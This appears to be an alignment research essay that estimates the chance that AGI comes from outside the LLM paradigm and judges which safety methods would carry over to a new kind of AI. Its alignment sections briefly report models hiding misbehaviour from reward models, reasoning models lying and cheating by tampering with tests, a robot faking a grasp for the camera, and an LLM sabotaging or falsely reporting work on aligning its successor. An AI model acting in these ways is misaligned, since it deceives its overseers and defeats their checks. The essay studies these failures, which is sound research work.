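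Predicting text with a neural network was an old idea too. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences made from a 29-word vocabulary. The transformer was newer. The lecture slides *Attention & Transformers* trace attention to a 2014 paper on translation by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, when neural translation had only just caught up with older statistical systems. In 2017 researchers at Google created the transformer by keeping attention and removing the recurrent network around it. Jürgen Schmidhuber has pointed out that a network he described in the early 1990s is mathematically close to a simplified transformer, but few people working on language in 2010 had such a design in mind.

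The reasoning models of 2024 combined reinforcement learning with written chains of thought, which researchers had been prompting LLMs to produce since about 2022. Rewarding correct answers works only if the model sometimes produces one, so the method could not work until LLMs were good enough.

| New leader | Took over | Main idea in print | Position while the previous method led |
|---|---|---|---|
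| Symbolic AI, over perceptrons | About 1970 | 1950s | Already working |
| Kernel methods | 1990s | 1964 | Overlooked |
| Deep networks | 2012 | 1980s | Dismissed, and waiting for computing power and data |
| Deep reinforcement learning (as the expected road to AGI) | About 2015 | 1950s | Waiting for deep networks |
| Transformers trained on text | 2018 to 2020 | 1990 for the training task, 2017 for the design | Task waiting for computing power, design unconceived until the mid-2010s |
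| Reasoning models | 2024 | About 2022 | Waiting for good LLMs |

Only the transformer can reasonably be described as unconceived ten years before it became the dominant method. That judgment partly reflects hindsight, because anyone who searches old journals for precursors of a successful method will find some, and the same journals contain hundreds of ideas that led nowhere. The researchers who gave up on neural networks also had decent reasons both times.

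### What someone could have guessed in 1990

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote about "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought that someone forced in 1990 to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have given a 10–20% chance to the family of methods that looked promising in 2016. If asked to guess only what prosaic AGI would look like, they could have given those methods 20–40%.

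Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about this in 1990, but they could have named symbolic reasoning, a huge database of common sense like Cyc, neural networks, simple robots that learn by acting, simulated evolution, a copy of the brain, or "something else". An even split among those seven options gives each about 14%, so Christiano's figure didn't require special foresight.

The probability depends on how broadly one describes the family, and Christiano drew its boundary after seeing which methods had done well. Suppose the person in 1990 gave neural networks 15%, then gave text prediction a 20% chance of being the main training task and something like the transformer a 10% chance of being the design. Their probability for today's LLMs would have been 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.3%. In 2016, Christiano thought developers would most likely train a superhuman prosaic AI by reinforcement learning.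 That was a reasonable guess, and half right, but he didn't predict that they would first pretrain it on most of the internet.

Nobody has built AGI yet, so we can say only that the family of approaches he had in mind is leading 36 years later. His claim holds up reasonably well at the level of broad families. A careful person in 2026 can probably name the broad family that the first AGI will belong to, but would be unwise to be very confident about the details.

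### How long a leading method lasts

In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander estimates how long the next paradigm will take to arrive from how long the present one has lasted. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again.

The estimate follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the method at a random moment in its life. The fraction $f$ of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the method is $a$ years old, its total life is $a/f$. A successor arrives within $t$ years if $a/f < a + t$, or in other words if $f > a/(a+t)$. The chance of that is

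$$1 - \frac{a}{a+t} = \frac{t}{a+t}.$$

This probability reaches 25% at $t = a/3$ and 50% at $t = a$. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so there is a 25% chance of an equally big advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, was 16 years old, so there is a 25% chance of an advance as big as that within about five years and a 50% chance within 16.

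The assumption that we are asking at a random moment is doubtful, because people ask how long LLMs will last when LLMs are doing well. The starting date is also arbitrary. Counting from the introduction of attention in 2014 moves the 25% point for LLMs from three years to four.

A bigger problem is that Alexander uses only one event at a time, although he lists six. Suppose that changes arrive at random at some constant but unknown rate, and that $n$ of them have arrived in the $T$ years since the first one, counting that one. With a standard prior for an unknown rate (probability density proportional to $1/\lambda$ for a rate $\lambda$), the chance of another within $t$ years is

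$$1 - \left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{n},$$

which reduces to Alexander's formula when $n = 1$. The result depends heavily on which of his landmarks one counts:

| Landmarks counted | n | T | Another within 4 years | Another within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer only | 1 | 9 | 31% | 53% |
| Deep learning only | 1 | 16 | 20% | 38% |
| 1950s, 1967, 2010 and 2017 | 4 | 70 | 20% | 41% |
| All six | 6 | 70 | 28% | 55% |
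| The four since 2010 | 4 | 16 | 59% | 86% |

The last row includes RLHF and chain of thought, which most people now count as part of the present paradigm. That row therefore measures how often developers make a large improvement, while the first three come closer to measuring how often they replace one method with another. Alexander chose only steps that led to LLMs, so the list leaves out expert systems and kernel methods and can't be used to count how often the leading method changed.

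The number of researchers has also grown. Alexander thinks this growth roughly cancels out the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and that AI researchers will now speed up progress. If breakthroughs instead came in proportion to research effort, and effort doubled every three years, roughly as NeurIPS submissions have, there would be a 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance within 13 months. That is nearly three times as soon as the estimate that ignores growth in effort. But most of that effort goes into improving LLMs, so this surely exaggerates the chance of replacing them.

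We can test the formula on the past. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) opened in July 2020 and concerned language modelling in December 2025. Transformers were three years old when it opened, so the formula would have given a successor about a 64% chance by December 2025, but none came. A similar question on the betting site Manifold, *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer*, resolved "no" at the end of 2024. These misses suggest that the formula overestimates the chance of replacement for a method that companies are spending heavily to improve. But two overlapping misses don't refute a probability of 64%, and someone who regards reasoning models as an advance on the scale of the transformer could count the first as a hit.

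### Whether a new paradigm would delay AGI

Alexander's main point is that AGI could still be near even if LLMs can't reach it, though people often conclude otherwise. Even if AGI needs an advance as big as deep learning itself, he gives that advance a 25% chance of arriving in about five years. He also expects it to take effect quickly because developers now have the chips. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. If LLMs stopped improving, he expects that companies would spend a few confused months trying other proposals, and then progress would resume from where it had stopped.

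Reasoning models did spread about that fast. OpenAI released a preview of its first one in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model by January 2025. But both companies were adding a stage of training to LLMs they already had. A learner that keeps changing its weights for each user would be much less suited to today's data centres.

A new method would also start without many of the small improvements made to the old one. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates that algorithmic efficiency (how much less computing power a given result needs) grows about threefold a year, mostly through many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. At that rate, efficiency grows about 20,000-fold in nine years. A new method would inherit some of these improvements, such as better-filtered data, but its developers would have to find the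 rest again, though AI agents might do this quickly. Alexander is right that a shift needn't delay AGI by decades, but "a few months" looks like the optimistic end of the range, both to forecasters who follow the consensus and to sceptics.

### Reserving probability for what nobody has thought of

Forecasters can reserve some probability for an unknown route to AGI, as the scientist in the earlier example did for an unknown theory. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed doing this formally by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the options listed", and always giving it some probability.

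Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, worked out how to adjust a catch-all hypothesis when somebody proposes a new theory. The new theory's probability comes out of the catch-all, and the ratios among the older hypotheses stay the same. Suppose a forecaster gives the present paradigm 60%, JEPA 10%, brain-like AGI 5% and the catch-all 25%. If a new proposal then seems to deserve 5%, the catch-all falls to 20%, and the present paradigm is still six times as likely as JEPA.

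Earman himself saw a problem with taking each new theory's probability out of the catch-all. If each new proposal takes a fifth of what is left, a catch-all of 25% shrinks to 2.7% after ten proposals, and the eleventh starts at about 0.5%, however good it is. A forecaster can avoid this by raising the catch-all again when new ideas keep turning up, since their arrival suggests that the list was incomplete.

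It is also unclear how evidence should change the probability of the catch-all, because "something else" is too vague to imply how likely any result is. Suppose the listed options together have a probability of 75%, and a new result was 60% likely if one of them is right. If the result was also 60% likely under the catch-all, the catch-all stays at 25%. If it was only 20% likely, the catch-all falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 10%. Nothing determines which likelihood is right, so an honest forecaster ends up with a range of probabilities for the catch-all.

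*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) warns that, under Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules, someone who keeps adding hypotheses designed to fit existing data may never settle on the true one, even after adding it. The proposed remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old evidence. That would also be a good rule for arguments about LLMs, where critics and supporters both tend to produce explanations after the results are in.

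None of this determines how big the catch-all should be. One way to get a number is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a sample contains $N$ observations, and $N_1$ of them are of a kind seen exactly once, then the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about

$$\frac{N_1}{N}.$$

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 20 birds, and three of them belong to species she saw only once. The chance that the next bird is from a new species is about 3/20, or 15%, because if we pick one of the 20 birds at random and pretend she saw it last, its species would be new to her only if it was one of those three.

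For AI, we can take eight leading or much-favoured methods: symbolic programs, perceptrons, expert systems, kernel methods, deep networks, deep reinforcement learning, transformers trained on text, and reasoning models. Two are symbolic, five are neural networks and one is a kernel method. Only the kernel family appears once, so the estimated chance that the next method belongs to a new family is 1/8, or 12.5%. If we instead treat all eight as different kinds, the estimate is 8/8, or 100%. Eight observations are far too few for a precise figure, and they aren't the independent draws the formula requires. Still, the contrast matches the lesson from 1990, since the next method will almost certainly be new in its details but will probably belong to a known family.

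### What the surveys and forecasts measure

The best-known survey about method concerns the sufficiency claim. AAAI, an international society of AI researchers, published it with its report on the future of the field (AAAI 2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part, and that 76% of those who answered the question thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. It also reports that 60% expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic.

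The 76% is a share of respondents, though people often quote it as the probability that present methods will fail. If the sceptics meant a 20% chance of success and everyone else meant 70%, the average chance of success would be 0.76 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.7 = 32%. The question was also about scaling, which leaves out new kinds of training, and respondents answered it before the results of 2026. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the respondents were academics and only 19% worked in companies. Academics may be less biased by commercial interest, but they see less of what the companies are building.

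The DeepMind researchers agree with the majority in one sense, since *From AGI to ASI* describes a "relatively broad consensus" that today's recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI. The paper distinguishes evolutions of the paradigm, such as continual learning, better memory and replacements for attention like Mamba, from true paradigm shifts, such as completely new architectures or training methods. The researchers think some evolutions will be necessary. They consider true shifts nearly impossible to predict and think they would probably come only after the evolutions had reached a ceiling. A supporter and a critic of deep learning could both accept this and still disagree about whether today's methods "suffice".

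Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who co-wrote the paper, gave "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to a November 2026 report on the news site Digg. So he evidently doesn't think the missing pieces will take long to find. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years. Neither forecast directly measures any of the four claims, because both could come true with or without a new method.

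The same goes for the most aggressive published forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They expect that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Most of their forecasting methods extend trends in how much today's models speed up research, so these forecasts rely on present AI techniques getting at least as far as automated researchers. They leave open what those automated researchers would then build.

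These forecasts have also moved a lot. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had hardly changed. Three months later they shortened them sharply, mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance.

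Larger panels expect AGI later:

- 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, as of February 2026.
- In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. The bar was high. The system had to beat a 90th-percentile professional at most tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost.
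- Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of a question about the same milestone can shift the answers by ten to 15 years.

The expert panel has been too cautious before. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the panel's median member gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so within about a year. The panel gave its date of 2050 in April and May 2026, before the big mathematical results, so its members might well choose an earlier date now.

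Jonathan Frankle bet Sasha Rush, another machine-learning researcher, that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the state of the art on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which mirrors the bet, has traded at 64%, while forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) have put the chance at 98%. Much of the gap may come from the wording. A Manifold trader who asked Rush about models that send each token to one of several specialised subnetworks reported that Rush would count them if the subnetworks were transformers. Hybrids that mix attention with state-space layers are harder to classify.

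Frankle will probably win the bet, but the result will tell us little about AGI. Even if a state-space model pretrained on text had taken the lead, it would still belong to the present paradigm. The bet measures how long one component lasts, so its result is only slight evidence about the resemblance claim and almost none about whether the paradigm is sufficient for AGI.

The companies that have invested most in transformers are looking for something better. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, quotes Altman betting that researchers will find an architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on recurrent networks. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 reports in *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) that Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. A better architecture would help LLMs at least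 as much as it would help any rival approach.

### A defensible range

The later AGI arrives, the more time there is for someone to discover a new method. For three dates taken from the forecasts, the table uses Alexander's formula to give the chance that an advance as big as the transformer arrives by then. Such an advance might become part of LLMs, as RLHF did, so the third column gives a rough judgement of how likely it is to put the first AGI outside the present paradigm. This likelihood is higher for later dates because, if AGI takes until 2050, present methods have probably stalled.

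| First AGI | Advance as big as the transformer by then | Chance that it puts AGI outside the paradigm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2/11 = 18% | 30% | 5% |
| 2033 | 7/16 = 44% | 50% | 22% |
| 2050 | 24/33 = 73% | 90% | 65% |

Someone who gives the three dates 40%, 30% and 30% gets a 28% chance of a paradigm shift before the first AGI. Someone who mostly believes the company leaders, and gives the dates 70%, 20% and 10%, gets 15%. Someone closer to the expert panel, with 10%, 30% and 60%, gets 46%. A defensible range is therefore about 15–45%. If developers eventually build AGI, the first-arrival claim has a probability of about 55–85%.

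A smaller departure from the methods of December 2026, such as a pretrained network that keeps changing its weights as it works, is more likely. The chance of at least one such change is probably above 50%, given how many researchers think something of the kind is necessary. The chance that the first AGI won't use neural networks at all is much lower, perhaps 5%. The Good–Turing figure of 12.5% is higher, but it doesn't account for the evidence from the brain or the amount of money invested in neural networks.

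The estimated chance of another change of approach would rise most if AI systems went a long time without getting better at original research, because both a later arrival of AGI and the need for a new method would become more likely. Steady gains in their ability to do open-ended research would lower the estimate. Automated AI research could lower it by bringing AGI closer, or raise it by making it easier to search for alternatives.

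A promising rival might be hard to recognise at first. Suppose that at some small budget its loss is 20% higher than a transformer's but falls faster as the budget grows, with an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.07 instead of 0.05. It would overtake the transformer only once the budget had grown by a factor of $1.2^{1/0.02} = 1.2^{50}$, or about 9,000. With an exponent of 0.06, the factor would be about 80 million. Researchers who compare methods only at small scale would reject both rivals. If a rival's measured exponent stayed clearly higher over three or four orders of magnitude, that would be a good reason to move towards the top of the range, even while its results were still worse.

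## Which alignment methods depend on today's kind of AI

If the first AGI has a 15–45% chance of coming from outside the present paradigm, alignment researchers need to know which of their methods would still work on it. Researchers may be able to run a method on the new system, and what the method taught them about LLMs may also be true of that system. The first kind of transfer is much more common than the second, and people who disagree about transfer often mean different kinds.

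### Training on human or written feedback

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score $r$ such that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, but penalise it for drifting too far from the pretrained model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives to an answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, training ideally ends with probabilities

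$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In a common variant, an AI model makes the comparisons, following principles that the developers have written down.

The method relies on a pretrained model that already behaves well some of the time. Suppose the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is 50 times larger for a helpful answer than for anything else. Training would then raise the helpful answer's probability from 10% to 85%, but if the probability started at one in a million, training would raise it only to 0.005%. Pretraining on human text makes helpful behaviour common enough for feedback to select it.

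Training on preferences changes little with a new architecture, as long as developers still pretrain the model on text. For example, diffusion language models fill in blanks in no fixed order, so they don't directly give the probability of a whole answer, which preference training requires. *A2D* (2025) describes a workaround that estimates this probability by sampling different sets of blanks.

The results of such training carry over to other architectures less well than the method does. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three ordinary transformers (a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen) to refuse harmful requests. Architecture affected how reliably they could steer the refusals afterwards, even though the three models were closely related.

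Much less of this method would carry over to a system that never learned from human text. Developers could still collect comparisons and train a reward model, but the system would produce little humanlike behaviour to select, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model would only keep the system close to a useless one.

### Behavioural tests

Behavioural tests put a system in a situation, such as one where it could cheat unnoticed, and record what it does. They don't depend on how the system works internally, so most existing tests, and the software that runs them, should work on any system that can read instructions and act on them.

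The conclusions drawn from the tests are less secure. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattering LLMs might predict nothing about a system that learned in another way. The conclusions also depend on the system staying the same after the test. If a model behaves well in 300 independent trials, a tester can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 1% of the time in such situations, because $0.99^{300}$ is about 5%. If the system keeps changing its weights as it works, that result applies only to the version that was tested.

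More sophisticated testing has the same weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a way to estimate the risk of rare harmful answers from a small sample of queries and extrapolate it to up to a thousand times more queries. The extrapolation works only if the model stays the same across all of them.

### Deliberately flawed models

Researchers sometimes build a fault into a model to study it, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. They might train a model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues to find it, or train it on a narrow set of bad examples and see how far the bad behaviour spreads.

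Fine-tuning a model on one kind of harmful or incorrect answer can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called "emergent misalignment". *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports similar levels of this effect in the ordinary version of GPT-4o and in a version that had never had safety training.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) suggests that how malicious a model's answer is depends on how close the question lies to the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representations. Closer questions tended to get more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The paper also found no general "misalignment direction" that carried over from one flawed model to another.

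If this is right, a fault spreads from the bad examples to whatever the original model represents as similar to them. A system that learned mostly from video would represent different things as similar, so the same examples might produce a different fault. Researchers could reuse the experimental design, and coding agents would make the old experiments easy to repeat. Until then, the findings from LLMs would only be hypotheses about the new system.

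### Interpretability by sparse features

Each layer of a transformer passes on a long list of numbers, $x$, in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the list as a sum of features, $\sum_i h_i v_i$, where each $v_i$ is a fixed direction and $h_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training reduces

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_i h_i v_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |h_i|,$$

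and the second term pushes most of the $h_i$ to zero. Researchers then look at which texts activate a feature, and can add its direction to the model's activity to steer what it writes.

The method assumes that concepts correspond to directions and that only a few are active at once. Neither assumption is obviously specific to transformers. Any general system presumably needs only a small part of its knowledge for a given task. But researchers still have to find where such a system stores its information and in what form.

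Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) made the most careful comparison of features so far, in *Towards Universality*. They trained sparse autoencoders on a small transformer, Pythia, and on a Mamba model of similar size, then ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity matched it best. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for two Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data, and 0.81 for two autoencoders trained on the same model. Changing the architecture therefore barely lowered the correlation. However, the best matches were mostly simple features, such as single words or punctuation marks, and the complex concepts that safety researchers care about matched less closely.

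A newer comparison provides much weaker evidence, though it looks stronger. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of a Mamba model's features have a counterpart in Pythia. They counted two features as counterparts if more than 35% of the tokens that activated either feature activated both. They chose that threshold after seeing the data, and no pair scored above 41%. Two unrelated features that were each active on 52% of tokens would reach 35% by chance. Sparse features shouldn't be active that often, but without a comparison against random pairs, nobody can tell how much of the overlap exceeds chance.

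The autoencoders in that study also had different numbers of features for the two models, which can badly distort a comparison. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) withdrew its earlier figures for this reason. With matched autoencoders, 11.2% of the Mamba model's features responded selectively to market conditions, compared with 1.95% of the transformer's. So the two architectures can spread the same information across their features quite differently.

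Using the tools to intervene on a model is a harder test than matching features, and the results are mixed. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) found that most of the methods it tested worked on Mamba and another recurrent model, RWKV, though steering often had a smaller effect than in transformers. The methods mainly used the lists of numbers that pass between layers, which recurrent models also have.

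Many recurrent models also keep a memory in a matrix, a table of numbers that each token updates. An ordinary feature is a list of numbers, so it can't replace one of these updates. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) therefore designed features with the same shape as the updates. The test was to replace one of the model's own updates with the matching feature and check whether the output was closer to the original than when the update was simply deleted.

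| Model | Share of positions where the feature beat deletion |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 48% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.3% |

Beating deletion is a weak test, and the last two results are no better than chance. The failure on the larger Qwen is worrying because the autoencoder reconstructed that model's memory more accurately than the smaller one's. A researcher who had checked only the reconstruction would have thought the tool was working. Young could also make the smaller Qwen produce words it normally wouldn't, but the same technique had no effect in 3,600 trials on Mamba-2.

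Diffusion models gave better results. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two of them, Dream and LLaDA, and on two ordinary LLMs of similar size. To adapt the method, they had to decide whether to train on the blanks or on the visible words, and how to steer a model that revises its text over 30 rounds. Steering in the deep layers then typically scored 2 to 10 times higher than in the ordinary LLMs, on a measure that combines how strongly the intended concept appears with how fluent the text is. In one middle layer, though, the ordinary Qwen model did slightly better than Dream. The diffusion models' advantage may come partly from having 30 chances to intervene.

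Some changes can make alignment methods harder to use even if they don't replace the transformer. Many recent LLMs send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, sometimes out of 256 or more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that when a researcher alters one layer of such a model, later layers may route tokens to different subnetworks, which makes it hard to tell what caused the change in the output.

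Every model in these experiments was a neural network trained on sequences of data, and nearly all were trained to predict text. The experiments show that interpretability tools can be redesigned to work on a different architecture. They are much weaker evidence about systems trained on something else, since the features may match across architectures mainly because the models were trained on the same text.

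### Reading a model's written reasoning

When a reasoning model works through a problem in words, a person or another AI can read the steps and look for signs of bad intentions. This needs no special tools, but it works only if the model does its important thinking in human language and the text reflects that thinking reasonably well.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is the most fragile of the five methods, because even an AGI built with today's deep learning might not reason in words. Researchers could still monitor such a system's actions. They might also train a translator to turn its internal activity into English, which would be easier if different AI systems represent the world in similar ways.

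The table gives rough judgements of what would be left of each method after two kinds of change.

| Method | New architecture, still pretrained on human text | New kind of learning, with little human text |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback training | Nearly everything | The procedure, but perhaps not its good effects |
| Behavioural tests | Nearly everything | The tests, but not what scores on them predict |
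| Deliberately flawed models | Designs, and probably many findings | Designs only |
| Sparse features | The idea, after some redesign | The idea, if concepts are still sparse |
| Written reasoning | Everything or nothing, depending on whether it still writes | Probably nothing |

### Two ways for the work to carry over

The optimistic view is that most recent alignment research would transfer directly, apart from work on written reasoning, because much of it consists of good questions and reusable experimental designs. Researchers who study hidden goals in LLMs, for example, could ask the same questions about the systems that replace them. The main worry is that the new systems would generalise differently, so researchers could repeat an experiment successfully but learn little about how the system will behave in other situations.

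LLM alignment could also help indirectly if LLMs do much of the work of designing, training and monitoring their successors. A misaligned LLM might sabotage that work or pass on its own goals. Even an LLM with no such goals could cause a disaster by wrongly reporting that it had aligned its successor. So it is especially valuable to train LLMs to be honest and to try hard on work that nobody can easily check. One drawback is that more useful LLMs would also speed up the successor's arrival.

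Indirect transfer doesn't require the new system to resemble an LLM, so it is the more robust of the two arguments if the paradigm shift is large. But it requires LLMs to be heavily involved in developing that system. If a small team invents the new method mostly by itself and the method improves very fast, aligned LLMs might have little time to help. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic makes heavy involvement more likely than it looked a year or two ago.

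### Byrnes's argument that the niceness would vanish

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that today's LLMs really are well behaved, and aren't secretly plotting, because of the way pretraining turns observations into behaviour. He expects the next paradigm to lack this mechanism. When a polite person in the training text says "thanks", training makes the LLM more likely to produce "thanks" itself in a similar place.

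Brains work differently. Someone who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns what he wants and how the queue works, but joins it only if she wants ice cream. People do copy one another, but Byrnes thinks they do so because they want to, and that those wants come from innate rewards. A brain-like AGI would likewise learn a great deal about kindness by watching people, without coming to want to be kind. What it wants would come from its reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that makes it care about people.

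He uses invented numbers to illustrate how much of LLMs' ability comes from imitation. Before training, a model might have a $10^{-50}$ chance of producing a certain difficult proof. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, RLHF to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers to 30%. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement, or about 95%. But counting in factors of ten overstates pretraining's contribution, since the last step turns a model that nearly always fails into a useful one. It is also hard to describe the new construction in the Unique Games proof as something people would have written in the same situation.

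Byrnes expects most current methods to fail on brain-like AGI:

- **Feedback.** Developers could use a reward model trained on human judgements, but it can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught". RLHF gets away with this because it only nudges a pretrained model. A brain-like system would need much stronger training to become capable of anything, and would learn to exploit the difference.
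- **Oversight by weaker AIs.** Suppose an AI has spent six months building a company. A supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what it has learned in that time, so checking 0.1% of the decisions is nearly as much work as checking all of them.
- **Interpretability.** In his *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he objects that some learned knowledge may have no simple description, that there would be millions of items to examine, and that they would keep changing. A company that kept pausing its AI to examine them would lose to one that didn't.

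In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that RLHF, interpretability and control (ways of limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI can do) carry over straightforwardly to brain-like AI. According to a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, a brain-like algorithm would probably perform better if developers modified it to imitate good human data on a huge scale, even though brains don't do this. If so, commercial pressure would lead developers to restore some of what Byrnes expects to disappear.

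Greenblatt is right that developers could run RLHF on a brain-like system, but the system might still learn to hide its misbehaviour, as Byrnes fears. They mainly disagree about whether good behaviour survives strong reinforcement learning. LLMs can provide some evidence, because developers keep increasing the share of training that rewards success. Byrnes cites reports that the early reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier models, but notes that bugs in some of their training tasks rewarded cheating. If dishonesty keeps rising with the amount of reinforcement learning after developers fix the bugs, his argument will be much stronger.

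His argument also gives reason to doubt the resemblance claim even if AGI comes from the present paradigm. He thinks that if LLMs reach AGI, it will probably be through much more reinforcement learning and some form of continual learning, which would remove most of his reasons for trusting today's models.

### What happened to alignment work at the last shift

Alignment researchers have already seen the expected route to AGI change once, from reinforcement-learning agents to models that predict text. Their earlier work varied widely in how useful it remained.

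The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on "agent foundations", the mathematics of idealised reasoners. This work included a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. It didn't depend on any particular way of building AI, so the arrival of LLMs couldn't refute it, but LLM developers have hardly used the mathematics. In 2024 MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public communication. Some of MIRI's concepts did spread. In 2015 it introduced "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it, as a technical problem, and corrigibility was one of the behaviours that Paulo and colleagues tried to steer in Mamba. For example, they asked the model whether it would consent to a change that made it use more slang.

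Research on reinforcement-learning agents produced many examples of programs exploiting loopholes in their goals, such as one that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. As Byrnes recounts, many people stopped worrying about such loopholes once ChatGPT seemed to understand what they meant. The problem returned when developers began rewarding models for passing software tests, because a model can pass by tampering with the tests. The warnings from the earlier research therefore apply well to LLMs, but its specific remedies, such as mathematical penalties for side effects in small simulated worlds, have had much less influence on them.

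Learning from human preferences was the main success. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Legg, showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of their answers. Within five years, developers were using the same method to turn raw language models into assistants.

That experiment raises problems for both sides of this argument. The robot started from random movements and had no human behaviour to imitate, so feedback can evidently train a simple agent from scratch. But another simulated robot in the same project, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This is a small example of the failure that Byrnes predicts for much more capable systems.

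Interpretability methods have also carried over from one kind of model to another before. Researchers traced the first "circuits" in image-recognition networks, and *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) reports that steering vectors for GPT-2 grew out of work on older recurrent language models. These successes are easier to remember than the projects that ended without much notice, so past methods seem to have transferred more successfully than they did.

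The last shift also happened to help alignment. It replaced agents that learned from rewards with models trained on a vast amount of human writing, which made preference learning work far better. A move to brain-like AGI would go in the opposite direction. A reasonable estimate of the direct transfer rate (the share of the value of present alignment work that would survive) for such a move is perhaps 10–40%, mostly from tests, experimental designs and warnings. For a shift to something like JEPA, which would keep deep networks and might still learn partly from text, 40–70% is more plausible. Indirect transfer would add to the total in both cases, and could be worth more than direct transfer if LLMs do most of the work of building the new systems.

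## How much alignment research should prepare for a change of approach

The more time alignment researchers spend on an AGI nobody has built yet, the less they have for the systems that exist. How they should divide their time depends on the chance of a shift in approach (about 15–45%), how soon AGI arrives, how much warning researchers get and who does the later work.

### Christiano's case for known methods

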